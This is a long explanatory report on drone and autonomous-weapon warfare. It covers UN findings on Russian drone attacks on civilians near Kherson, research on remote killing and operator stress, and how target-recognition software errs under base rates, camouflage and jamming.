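In November 2022 Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson, in southern Ukraine, to the left bank of the Dnipro river. UN investigators found that from July 2024 Russian drone crews on the left bank systematically attacked civilians on the right bank. The crews mostly flew quadcopters, small four-rotor drones sold for civilian use, which they had adapted to drop explosives. Some flew drones that explode on impact. Both kinds are remotely piloted weapons like the Predator, but far cheaper.

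Operators often have a very good view. For *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reviewed more than 100 videos from Russian drones in the region. In one, an unarmed person in civilian clothes tries to escape, and the plastic bag in the person's hand is visible. In others, the drone follows a bus on its regular route and drops a munition through the ventilation hatch in the roof.

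The most detailed investigation is *They are hunting us*, published in May 2025 by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The Commission interviewed 91 people, including victims, witnesses, medical staff and local officials. It also read more than 600 posts on the messaging service Telegram and examined more than 300 publicly posted videos of attacks, and it worked out where 124 of the videos were filmed. In some cases it traced and interviewed the person shown under attack, which is much better evidence of civilian status than clothing seen from above.

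The Commission reported almost 150 deaths, relying on official sources. Ukraine's prosecutor general had counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

The investigators had no access to the operators or their orders, so they had to infer intent from what the operators could see and how they acted. Most attacks took place in daylight, the victims were visibly civilian, and the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at those places and times. The operators' conduct also suggested intent. They chased people, sometimes over long distances, and some waited for a car to stop and its doors to open before they released the explosive. When a 33-year-old man hid under a tree, the drone stopped above him and dropped its explosive as he jumped aside. Attacks of this kind went on for more than ten months.

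The Commission linked the Russian units involved to Telegram channels that posted the videos, often with music, and called the operators "hunters". One post included a map with about 45 square kilometres coloured red and a statement that crews would destroy any transport there. Another included a warning to civilians that in the red zone "any movement is a target". The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians and, because the attacks were widespread and followed an organised policy, the crime against humanity of murder.

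The captions matter because a clear picture alone cannot establish what an operator believed. The monitoring mission saw footage of people in uniform, some of them armed, using unmarked cars on the Ukrainian side, so an operator might sincerely suspect that a civilian car carried soldiers. The law would still require him to verify this and to presume civilian status if doubt remained. That suspicion would also hardly explain attacks on marked ambulances or on a woman walking her dog. Most of the captions that the Commission quotes do not describe the victims as soldiers. The reason given is that they were in the area, and an operator who accepts that as sufficient does not need to identify anyone before attacking.

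*Deadly Drones* is more cautious about intent than the Commission. The monitors concluded that operators had "at the very least" failed to distinguish civilians or to verify their targets, and that in some cases they appeared to have attacked civilians deliberately. The monitors had not established who ran the Telegram channels or whether the posts reflected official policy. The Commission reached its stronger conclusion partly because it had connected the channels to particular units.

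The videos are also a skewed sample, since the people who posted them chose which strikes to show. An operator who saw a cyclist and decided not to attack would have had no strike to post. The footage is good evidence that many operators attacked people they could see were civilians, but it can't show what share of operators did so.

By October 2025 the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) had geolocated 247 more videos and interviewed another 226 people for a report that also covered deportations. It found the same pattern along more than 300 km of the river, in Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv provinces as well as Kherson. Local authorities in the three provinces counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. Crews had also begun to burn houses. One drone would break a hole in the roof and a second would drop an explosive through it, while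 others hovered nearby to keep neighbours from putting out the fire. The units all belonged to one formation, the "Dnepr" Group of Forces, so a few unusually cruel operators are unlikely to explain the attacks. The Commission added a finding of forcible transfer of population, which is also a crime against humanity.

The Commission reached no conclusion on Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians on the left bank. Russia did not let the investigators in and did not answer 35 written requests. The former residents the Commission interviewed had not witnessed such attacks, and it worried about the safety of anyone still there. A year later Russia was still refusing access, according to *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026).

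The lack of a finding against Ukrainian operators does not clear them. The monitoring mission verified that short-range drones had killed 61 civilians and injured 282 in Russian-occupied territory by April 2025, about 11 per cent of the casualties it attributed to these weapons. Some of the victims were in public buses and ambulances. The mission could not review Ukrainian footage of these areas because nobody had published any, whereas much of the case against the Russian crews rests on videos that they or people close to them published.

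### What the casualty counts leave out

In October 2026, short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380 in Ukraine, 19 per cent of the month's civilian casualties, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). The worst month near the front line had been June, when these drones killed 89 and injured 588. In UN News' *'Hunted' by drones* (2026), the head of the mission, Danielle Bell, describes people who feel hunted when they shop for food or walk their dogs.

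Such totals combine several kinds of harm, so they don't measure how often operators misidentify people. Some victims were civilians whom the operator recognised and attacked. Others died because an operator mistook them for soldiers, or because they stood too near a lawful target. Drones also scatter landmines, which kill people long after the flight. The monitors can usually establish that a victim was a civilian, but they seldom learn what the operator thought.

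The totals also can't be converted into a casualty rate, because there is no public count of attacks. If drone crews made 10,000 attacks in October, 448 casualties would mean one for every 22 attacks, but if they made 200,000, it would be one for every 446. Ukraine's defence ministry alone bought 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024, so the number of attacks may be very large. Casualties can fall for reasons unrelated to how well operators identify targets. They dropped in Kherson region in October 2026, which the monitors think may partly reflect a temporary local ceasefire.

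The share of men among the casualties offers slight evidence about how operators identify targets. Of the 3,030 civilians whom short-range drones killed or injured up to April 2025, about two thirds were men. For other weapons in Kherson region, the share is usually 50 to 55 per cent. Drone operators, unlike artillery crews, can see whom they will hit, so the monitors suggest that operators may have assumed without checking that men were soldiers. That would fit the screeners' category of "men of military age" in Uruzgan. But the difference may instead arise because men were outdoors more. Drones often attack people on the road, while shells and bombs also hit people at home. The mission reports that 63 of the 81 people killed in private vehicles were men.

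### Does a screen make killing easier?

Critics of armed drones often argue that a screen turns killing into something like a video game. Others reply that a pilot who watches a man for weeks, sees him play with his children and then sees his body is closer to him than an artillery crew ever is. Each account could be true of some operators, and the research only partly supports either one.

The idea that distance weakens inhibitions goes back at least to the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites his 1965 follow-up, which varied how close the victim was. About two thirds of the volunteers obeyed to the end when the victim sat in another room, but only 30 per cent did when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

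Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues at California State University, Northridge, used ladybirds to test remote killing. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 students operated a machine that seemed to grind up the insects. Each had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten. (The machine was a fake and harmed none of them.) Students who worked it from another room over a video link killed more than those who sat next to it. Half of the remote group believed that the machine was on the other side of the country, but this made no significant difference, so the effect apparently came from the video link rather than the distance.

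A repeat of the experiment gave a weaker result. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, analysed data from 205 students. Beyond the required two, students at the machine killed 4.37 insects on average and those on the video link killed 4.96. If remoteness had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The remote students felt less bad about the killing, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion against 5.91 for the others. Students who felt worse also killed fewer insects, so remoteness may increase killing indirectly by weakening the negative emotion that restrains it. But the students reported their feelings only afterwards, so it is uncertain whether their feelings affected how many insects they killed or the reverse. The earlier experiment had found the opposite pattern, a significant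 difference in killing but not in emotion.

Katz and colleagues caution against applying results about insects and undergraduates to soldiers. The experiments also did not require anyone to tell a lawful target from a protected one, because every ladybird in the machine was equally permissible to kill. They measured how many insects people would kill when invited to. A soldier who finds killing easier might shoot more enemy fighters without shooting more civilians.

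Studies of real drone crews mostly concern their mental health. In a US Air Force survey of more than 1,000 operators, about 4 per cent showed signs of a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, according to *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*. Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan range from 12 to 17 per cent. For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (2016), Gal, Shelef and colleagues gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators, 78 per cent of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the cut-offs for a diagnosis. The sample was small, though, and operators may have been reluctant to admit distress to researchers who worked for the same armed forces.

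These results suggest that the screen gives operators some protection, but the review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* describes their rate of post-traumatic stress as comparable to that of some combat troops. It reports that operators had flashbacks of strike footage and felt guilt about the harm they had done, and it cites a study of US Army drone operators that found an incidence of 8.2 per cent within 24 months. The rates are hard to compare because some measure positive results on a screening survey and others measure new cases over two years.

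Even a firm figure would not show whether distress leads to restraint. Nightmares about a strike come after the operator has carried it out, and an operator who sleeps well may have refused many bad strikes. Researchers would have to compare operators' feelings with their decisions to fire or hold fire, and none of these studies did so.

Research on bystanders gives the second account some indirect support. *What I don't know can hurt you* surveyed 464 American adults in 2016 about a US pilot who could fire a missile at a farmhouse in Iraq. Inside were a maker of chemical weapons for Islamic State and one other person, whose identity varied between versions. People found the strike more acceptable when they knew nothing about the bystander than when they knew the bystander was innocent. If crews react in the same way, hours of watching could protect bystanders by showing the crew that they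 are innocent. The result is also a little alarming, because the law presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. Long watching also helps only if the crew interprets what it sees correctly, and in Kabul eight hours of watching made an aid worker look more dangerous.

Some crews have used the camera to spare people. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed drone that was spotting targets for a US battleship's guns. In May 2023, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, pleaded for his life by gesturing to a Ukrainian drone from his trench. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to Ukrainian lines.

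*Deadly Drones* describes a case that ended differently, in October 2024 in Antonivka, a settlement near Kherson. A 68-year-old man told monitors that he was driving home with his wife after buying vegetables when he noticed a drone behind the car. He stopped, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age, and raised his hands. The operator dropped an explosive on him and injured him. Like the enemy soldier whom the Ukrainian crew spared, he had appealed to an operator through a camera, and he could not have done much more to show that he was harmless. Psychological distance explains little of the difference in outcome, since both operators were watching by video. Orders and the habits of the unit seem likelier explanations.

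### Arkin's case for machines without fear

If the weakness is people's willingness to obey the rules, one remedy might be to take people out of the decision. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that robots could eventually break the rules of war less often than human soldiers do, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

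Arkin bases his argument on how soldiers behave, citing a 2006 US Army survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, and only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Anger made mistreatment more likely. Fear also endangers civilians, because a soldier who expects to be shot has a strong reason to fire before he is sure of his target. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire, or even approach and risk destruction to get a better look. Arkin adds that people under stress are prone to confirmation bias, and that a robot could record and report crimes by the soldiers around it.

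His design includes what he calls an ethical governor, software between the decision to attack and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against coded versions of the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks any that would break them.

Remotely piloted drones partly test the argument, because their operators are in little or no danger from the people they watch. The results are mixed. The crew in Uruzgan still feared for the troops on the ground. In Kherson, operators chased cyclists from across a river, and fear for their own lives can hardly have been the reason. A robot would go further by also removing anger, hatred and any wish to torment people. Expectations are harder to remove, because a target profile is itself an expectation that somebody sets before the launch, and ordinary software cannot detect that the profile was a bad idea.

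Arkin's critics reply that the same robot would carry out an unlawful instruction, whereas a person can refuse. In March 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw US soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Without being ordered to, he landed between the soldiers and a group of civilians and had the civilians flown to safety. The emotions Arkin wants to leave out of robots include the pity and disgust that can lead a soldier to disobey.

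Operators' refusal to attack civilians provides some protection, but not much. Thompson is famous partly because so few others at My Lai did anything to stop the killing. Nobody knows how many Russian operators declined to attack civilians in Kherson, but enough complied to keep the attacks going for more than a year. Still, a commander who orders crews to attack civilians has to find people who will obey, and every crew member is a possible witness. With autonomous weapons, the commander would need far fewer people, and one software change could apply to every weapon at once.

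Arkin answers that the governor could refuse unlawful orders more dependably than a frightened conscript, but this works only as long as the people who control the software want it to. His design lets a human override the governor and records who did so, and an army that owns the weapon can rewrite the governor's rules or remove it altogether. His argument is therefore strongest for crimes that soldiers commit against their commanders' wishes, as an angry patrol might after losing a friend. The governor offers much less protection when the crimes are a matter of policy, as the Commission found in Kherson. An unlawful policy can even be easier to automate than a lawful one. Software that attacks anything moving inside a red zone needs only a map and a motion detector, whereas lawful software would have to recognise the people and vehicles it must not attack.

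## How does an autonomous weapon recognise a target, and how often is it wrong?

A motion detector that triggers attacks inside a red zone is about the crudest target profile possible. Every autonomous weapon needs a profile because nobody looks at the sensor's reading before the weapon attacks. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper from Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, contrasts such weapons with guns and ordinary bombs, whose users choose where and when to strike. A soldier who launches an autonomous weapon instead chooses a description, and the weapon strikes whatever matches it. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the law of war, points out that the soldier therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

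### From a single measurement to a person with a rifle

The simplest target profiles consist of one measurement. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kg presses on it, and an anti-vehicle mine when the weight exceeds about 150 kg. Fewer things weigh that much, so the anti-vehicle mine has the narrower profile, but a tractor or a school bus will still set it off.

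Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions. The missile's receiver measures the frequency, length and spacing of the pulses, and its software compares these with stored profiles of enemy radars. Many air-defence radars transmit in patterns that civilian radars don't use, so these profiles can be fairly selective. But even *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends autonomous weapons, accepts that such missiles may home in on a civilian radar station.

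Speed and heading are good ways to recognise a missile. An object that skims the sea at 300 metres a second, straight towards a warship, is almost certainly not civilian. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, can find, track and fire at such objects without any input from its operator. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that militaries have so far mostly used weapons of this sort against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Many military transport planes and drones are slower than an airliner, and the electronic identification that military aircraft carry mainly helps an air force to recognise its own side. This weakens the argument in *Bombs, Bots* that military aircraft are also easy to recognise because they carry this identification and fly far faster than airliners.

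Ground vehicles are harder to recognise. Some anti-tank weapons detect the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle, and others detect its sound or the vibration it sends through the ground. A bulldozer or a combine harvester may also produce these. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that reacts to any hot engine. That profile might be good enough on a road that only an armoured column uses, but in ordinary traffic every running car would match it. The designer can narrow the profile, for instance to a hot engine in a hull of a certain length, but the weapon will then miss more tanks, such as those with a cold engine or half hidden behind a wall.

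Camera images allow much narrower profiles, such as the outline of one model of tank or, in the case of the pickup, a truck with a long object in the back. They also make it possible to target people, for example with a profile for "a person with a rifle", which has to combine a human figure, a long thin object, and a position that suggests the figure is holding it. In a hypothetical example from *Bombs, Bots*, a small armed drone with such software is sent into an enemy headquarters in a city. It kills three to five civilians because the software classifies mops and brooms as rifles and telephone receivers as pistols. Article 36 argues in *Targeting people* (2019) that states should prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people at all.

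### What the software learns

An image detector learns to recognise a tank from labelled photographs, not from a written description of its outline. Engineers collect the photographs, and people draw a box round each vehicle and label it. The detector, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable settings, then produces its own boxes and labels for the same photographs. A training program measures how far these differ from the human ones, adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process until the two sets mostly agree. The US military's main program for finding objects in drone and satellite images is called Maven. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

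In training, a model learns any pattern that separates the labels, including accidental ones. If most of the tanks in the photographs stand on mud and most of the lorries on tarmac, the model treats mud as evidence of a tank. This can produce strange errors. In Somalia in 2017, early Maven software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and a year later in Afghanistan it identified trees as people and rocks as buildings.

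The detector draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. People easily misread this score as a probability. They can take a score of 0.9 for "tank" to mean that nine out of ten such objects are tanks only if engineers have confirmed this on images like those the weapon will encounter. The detector also has no label for things outside its training. If it has learned ten kinds of military vehicle, it may label an unfamiliar farm machine as whichever of the ten it most resembles, and give that label a high score.

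Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score at which the software acts. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the real targets but also flags more civilian objects. No threshold eliminates both missed targets and false alarms unless the scores of military and civilian objects never overlap. The right choice depends on what happens after the software flags an object. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used software to draw boxes on new training images. They accepted any score above 0.35 because they then inspected the images and corrected mistakes, a check that a weapon without a supervisor would lack.

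Video complicates the choice, because a detector may examine every frame separately. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first detections in Somalia flickered on and off as the software found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also flagged so much that the analysts soon stopped using it. A weapon that attacked on a match in any single frame would have many chances to be wrong. If each frame of a harmless truck carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match in ten frames would be about 18 per cent. Successive frames are too alike for their errors to be independent, but designers still have good reason to require a match to persist across several frames.

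The law gives designers little help in choosing how high a weapon's confidence score must be before it attacks. Sari shows that states disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain refers to "substantial doubt". None of these standards translates directly into a score.

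### The same detector in a town and in a tank battle

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the share of the weapon's attacks that are wrong also depends on what is in the search area. In an invented example, a detector finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones, and it examines 1,000 vehicles in each of three places.

| Military vehicles among the 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Missed | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged vehicle is military |
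|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a town) | 19 | 1 | about 20 | 49% |
| 200 (a district near the front) | 190 | 10 | 16 | 92% |
| 900 (a tank battle) | 855 | 45 | 2 | 99.8% |

The detector has the same error rates in all three places, but the chance that a flagged vehicle is military depends on the share *p* of vehicles that are military. That chance is 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)). In the town, the detector would wrongly flag 2 per cent of the 980 civilian vehicles, which is about as many as all the military vehicles it finds. A loitering munition destroys itself on the first match, so in the town it would be about as likely to hit a civilian vehicle as a military one. The chance of hitting a military vehicle falls just short even of Norway's "more likely than not". The same munition could be a reasonable choice for a tank battle, where a much larger share of the vehicles is military.

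To make the detector's flags as reliable in the town as they are near the front, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate about twelvefold, from 2 per cent to about 0.16 per cent. They could get part of the way by raising the threshold. Suppose that a higher setting finds only 70 per cent of military vehicles but wrongly flags just 0.2 per cent of civilian ones. In the town, the detector would then flag 14 military vehicles and 2 civilian ones, a far better result than before. In the tank battle, the same change would prevent about two civilian vehicles from being flagged, but the detector would miss another 225 military ones. A commander there would have a strong reason to lower the threshold again, which would endanger civilians if it stayed low when the fighting moved into a town.

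Real conditions are harder than the example in two ways. The example assumes that the number of military vehicles is known, but a commander has to estimate it from reports that may be hours old, and the mix of vehicles changes when families flee or return. It also spreads errors evenly, whereas real errors tend to cluster, because a detector that misclassifies one flatbed lorry with a crane as a rocket launcher will probably do the same with others of that model. A detector with a low average error rate could therefore be wrong about nearly every vehicle at one building site.

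### Snow, branches and small objects

The 2 per cent in the example is made up, because no military appears to have published how often an autonomous weapon in service wrongly flags civilian vehicles as targets. The public evidence consists of research tests and journalists' accounts of Maven.

Tests tend to overstate a detector's accuracy because the test photographs, though kept out of the training set, often come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images. In war, the weather changes and the weapon may view targets from a steep angle. The enemy hides vehicles under nets and builds decoys. A plywood rocket launcher can have the features that the target profile requires, and a strike on it can hit whatever stands beside it. The weapon can also encounter local lorries and farm machines that appear in none of the photographs.

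Most researchers report average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit the objects. A perfect detector scores 100, but the score is not the percentage of correct answers.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors in conditions fairly close to those in the field. The test used 3,316 video frames that European companies and institutes had recorded at sites in France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars, vans, Soviet-designed tanks and howitzers, sometimes in snow or partly behind trees. The best detector scored 29.3. Under a stricter rule about how closely the detector's boxes must fit the objects, scores could exceed 60 for people who appeared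 large in the image, but no detector reached 10 for small objects filmed from the air. "Small" means less than about 32 by 32 pixels, which would include the 13-pixel-wide figure that a human observer has an even chance of identifying as a man or a woman.

These detectors had learned from civilian photographs, so their scores are weak evidence of what an army could achieve with its own data. Some detections also scored lower only because the box left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter in an attack. But the test was easier than a weapon's task in one important way, because Liezenga and colleagues merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class. A detector got full credit for labelling a tank as a vehicle. They acknowledge that a person would still have to judge whether the vehicle was a threat.

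Liezenga and colleagues also gave the detectors extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities. After this training, the best score on aerial views rose from 18.7 to 27.1, but the best score on ground views fell from 29.7 to 21.9. They conclude that military images are still crucial.

Camouflage makes detectors perform much worse, even on good photographs. Stein and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. When they tested it on seven of these types, it scored 86.6 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. They tried to recover the loss by adding altered training images, some with black bars across the vehicle and others with realistic camouflage painted on using image-editing software.

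| Training images | No camouflage | Branches and leaves | Netting | Multi-spectral covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With painted camouflage added | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Branches and nets break up a vehicle's outline, but multi-spectral covering, which is meant to hide the vehicle from several kinds of sensor, leaves the outline mostly intact. The painted images helped a great deal with branches and nets. They did not help with multi-spectral covering, which the editing software reproduced badly. After the researchers adapted the software with 14 real examples, the best score rose to 79.8. An army can therefore train a detector to recognise camouflage it has seen, but the enemy can change the camouflage.

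All 15 types in this test were military, and the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. The detector's main difficulty was telling armoured vehicles apart, which matters for avoiding fire on friendly tanks. The scores don't measure how often it would mistake a tractor under a net for a howitzer.

Researchers in this field often complain of scarce data. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, created thermal, night-vision, greyscale and obscured image sets because an existing collection of military drone images did not cover those conditions. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes artificial pictures of vehicles in dust storms, fog and snow, generated from as few as eight real photographs of each vehicle type. This method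 can't supply pictures of a local vehicle that nobody knew about.

Maven has had far more data but still performed poorly in new places. Press reports in 2024 said it correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and 30 per cent or less in snow, while soldiers identified 84 per cent. The military has since improved the system, so those figures are out of date. Manson's book covers a wider range of settings. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan managed 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the software had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Engineers tried more than 1,500 algorithms in 2021 and 2022 and kept about two dozen for use there.

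Long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a search area of 5 km by 5 km would produce 250 false alarms. People review Maven's detections before anyone attacks, so its operators can accept a low detection threshold that would be reckless on an unsupervised weapon. With that review in place, the US military relies heavily on Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

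The software can also be much better than people at noticing things. In Somalia it found a person hiding in bushes whom every analyst had missed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd who had walked into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran the video through Maven, it detected him in less than a second. This could save civilians if someone treats the detection of a person as a reason to stop the strike.

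Recognising targets has been harder on the weapon itself than at a command post. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition on the autonomous drones the United States is developing "has not been successful". The software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Part of the trouble was organisational, since algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to many kinds of drone. A small weapon also carries far less computing power than a headquarters, which matters because larger models generally did better in the European test. Neither that test nor the Dutch one tried large general-purpose models that can describe a whole scene in words, which Liezenga and colleagues suggest as a next step. Such models may well do better, if they can run on the weapon or it can connect to them over a link that the enemy has not jammed.

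Bateman and Manson also discuss why planners would accept more errors in the Pacific than in a city. Once commercial ships have had time to leave a stretch of sea, almost everything still there is likely to be hostile, even if the software can't tell one ship from another. This reasoning, like that for the tank battle in the table, depends on the civilians really having left.

### What the image does not contain

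Better cameras and more training data can reduce the errors described so far, because a tank looks different from a tractor. But distinction also depends on some facts that are not visible.

Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers, which are military objectives as a class. Once a sensor has correctly distinguished a launcher from a lorry, little else is needed to identify it as a target. A van, like the pickup, becomes a target only through its use. *Bombs, Bots* reports that both armies in Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount rapid assaults, but a van's outline does not show whether it holds ammunition or wounded soldiers.

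Armed civilians present a similar problem. Captain Cowan said that everybody in Afghanistan had a weapon. In such a place, a profile for "a person with a rifle" would correctly match guards, shepherds and policemen, since they do have rifles.

*Bombs, Bots* proposes a more cautious profile for wars in which fighters wear no uniform. The weapon would use object recognition to attack only people who are both armed and using their arms in a hostile way, for example by pointing them at friendly troops. This would exclude most armed civilians, but camera images often lack the detail needed to judge how a weapon is being used. At 4 cm per pixel, a rifle is about 25 pixels long and one or two pixels thick, so the software may find a line without being able to tell which end is the muzzle. Direct participation in hostilities also depends on purpose as well as action, so a shopkeeper who fires at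 looters, or a wedding guest who fires into the air, is still a protected civilian.

The cautious profile would also miss many lawful targets. A person can take a direct part in the fighting by keeping watch, directing mortar fire over a mobile phone or carrying supplies to a combat unit, all of which can look like ordinary life. Laying a roadside bomb can look like digging a ditch, and Afghan farmers have been killed because of this confusion. *Bombs, Bots* recommends treating such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence against them. This is sound advice for sparing civilians, but an army that followed it would have to leave much of the fighting against irregular forces to people rather than autonomous weapons.

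### Raised hands and wounded soldiers

Recognising surrender looks more feasible for a machine, because the law requires a visible sign and does not expect the attacker to infer intent. *Bombs, Bots* claims that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands and weapons laid on the ground, and that some weapons already do.

The idea that a weapon could recognise surrender has some merit. Software that locates shoulders, elbows and wrists in a picture is common, and to detect raised hands, it is easy to write a rule that both wrists must be above the head. There is much less evidence about weapons. The article's example is a set of South Korean sentry guns, but according to its footnote, which cites two articles from 2015, they only "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. There appears to be no published test of how often any weapon recognises a surrendering soldier.

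A sentry gun would have an easier time recognising surrender than a drone. It stands still, views people roughly from the side, and can reportedly broadcast a spoken warning and demand surrender. From directly overhead, arms raised straight up almost disappear against the head and shoulders, and at 4 cm per pixel a forearm is two or three pixels wide. A rifle dropped in long grass may not show in the image, while one slung across a surrendering man's back stays visible. People also raise their arms to wave, to shield their faces and to throw grenades, and not everyone who surrenders uses a standard sign. A Ukrainian drone crew understood the gestures Ruslan Anitin made from his trench near Bakhmut, but a rule based on wrist position might have missed them.

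Software that recognised 95 per cent of surrenders would fail to protect one surrendering soldier in twenty, whereas mistaking a fighter for someone surrendering would only let the fighter go. Designers could therefore set the threshold for recognising surrender so low that almost any raised arm stopped the attack. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to raise an arm whenever a drone appeared. Feigning surrender in order to attack is unlawful, but the software could not distinguish false surrenders from real ones in advance, and the army that owned the weapon would be tempted to raise the threshold.

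Wounds are even harder to recognise, because they have no agreed sign. A man lying motionless may be unconscious, dead, asleep or aiming a rifle, and the law protects the unconscious man but not the sleeping soldier or the sniper. A sharp image might show blood or a missing limb, but not whether the soldier can still fight. *Bombs, Bots* predicts that recognition will improve with better optics and image analysis. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined scenario in which a drone reports wounded soldiers to an AI assistant, which tells the operator that there is no valid target.

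Designers can avoid part of the problem by limiting what the weapon does. A weapon that makes a single strike can't return to kill the people it has just wounded, and *Bombs, Bots* suggests such limits for weapons that cannot recognise the wounded. Restricting the target profile to vehicles also helps, but a crew that has climbed out of a damaged tank with raised hands may be standing beside it, and the tank still matches the profile.

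## What have autonomous weapons done in war so far?

Militaries have used weapons that select their own targets for air defence for decades, and US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Landmines aside, the public record of their use against people, vehicles and buildings is much thinner. It contains one fairly well-documented attack that killed civilians, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, and several claims with less evidence. Most of these claims come from the war in Ukraine, where both armies fly huge numbers of drones and jam each other's radio links.

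### Jamming and the last stretch of the flight

A drone flown by radio needs two signals, the pilot's commands going out and the video coming back. A jammer covers them with noise, and it works best close to the target. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 20 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 m from it, the pilot's signal reaches the drone 10,000 times weaker than the noise. Better aerials and switching frequencies often help, but the link still tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot most needs it. Hills and trees also block the video as the drone descends.

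*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who joined a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and left six months later "a bit disillusioned" because he found the drones very easy to jam. Ukraine responded to jamming with terminal guidance software. Its forces began using the software on a large scale in 2025, in the small explosive drones that pilots fly through video goggles, and extended it to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

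In the simplest version, the pilot places a marker on the truck in the video. The software stores what that patch of the image looks like, searches each new frame for the closest match, and steers to keep the match in the middle of the picture. The software needs no radio link to do this. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes drones that fly the last few hundred metres this way. In a November 2025 Reuters report by Pavlov and Hunder, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away and could not have done so without the software.

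Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025). At the midpoints of these ranges, an army would need about seven drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and between one and two with it. The hit rate without it is uncertain, though. A Ukrainian official quoted by The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 gave 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as little as 10 per cent for new pilots.

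These rates measure how often a drone reached what it was aimed at. A drone aimed at a farmer's pickup counts as a success if it reaches the truck, so the rates do not measure distinction between civilians and military targets.

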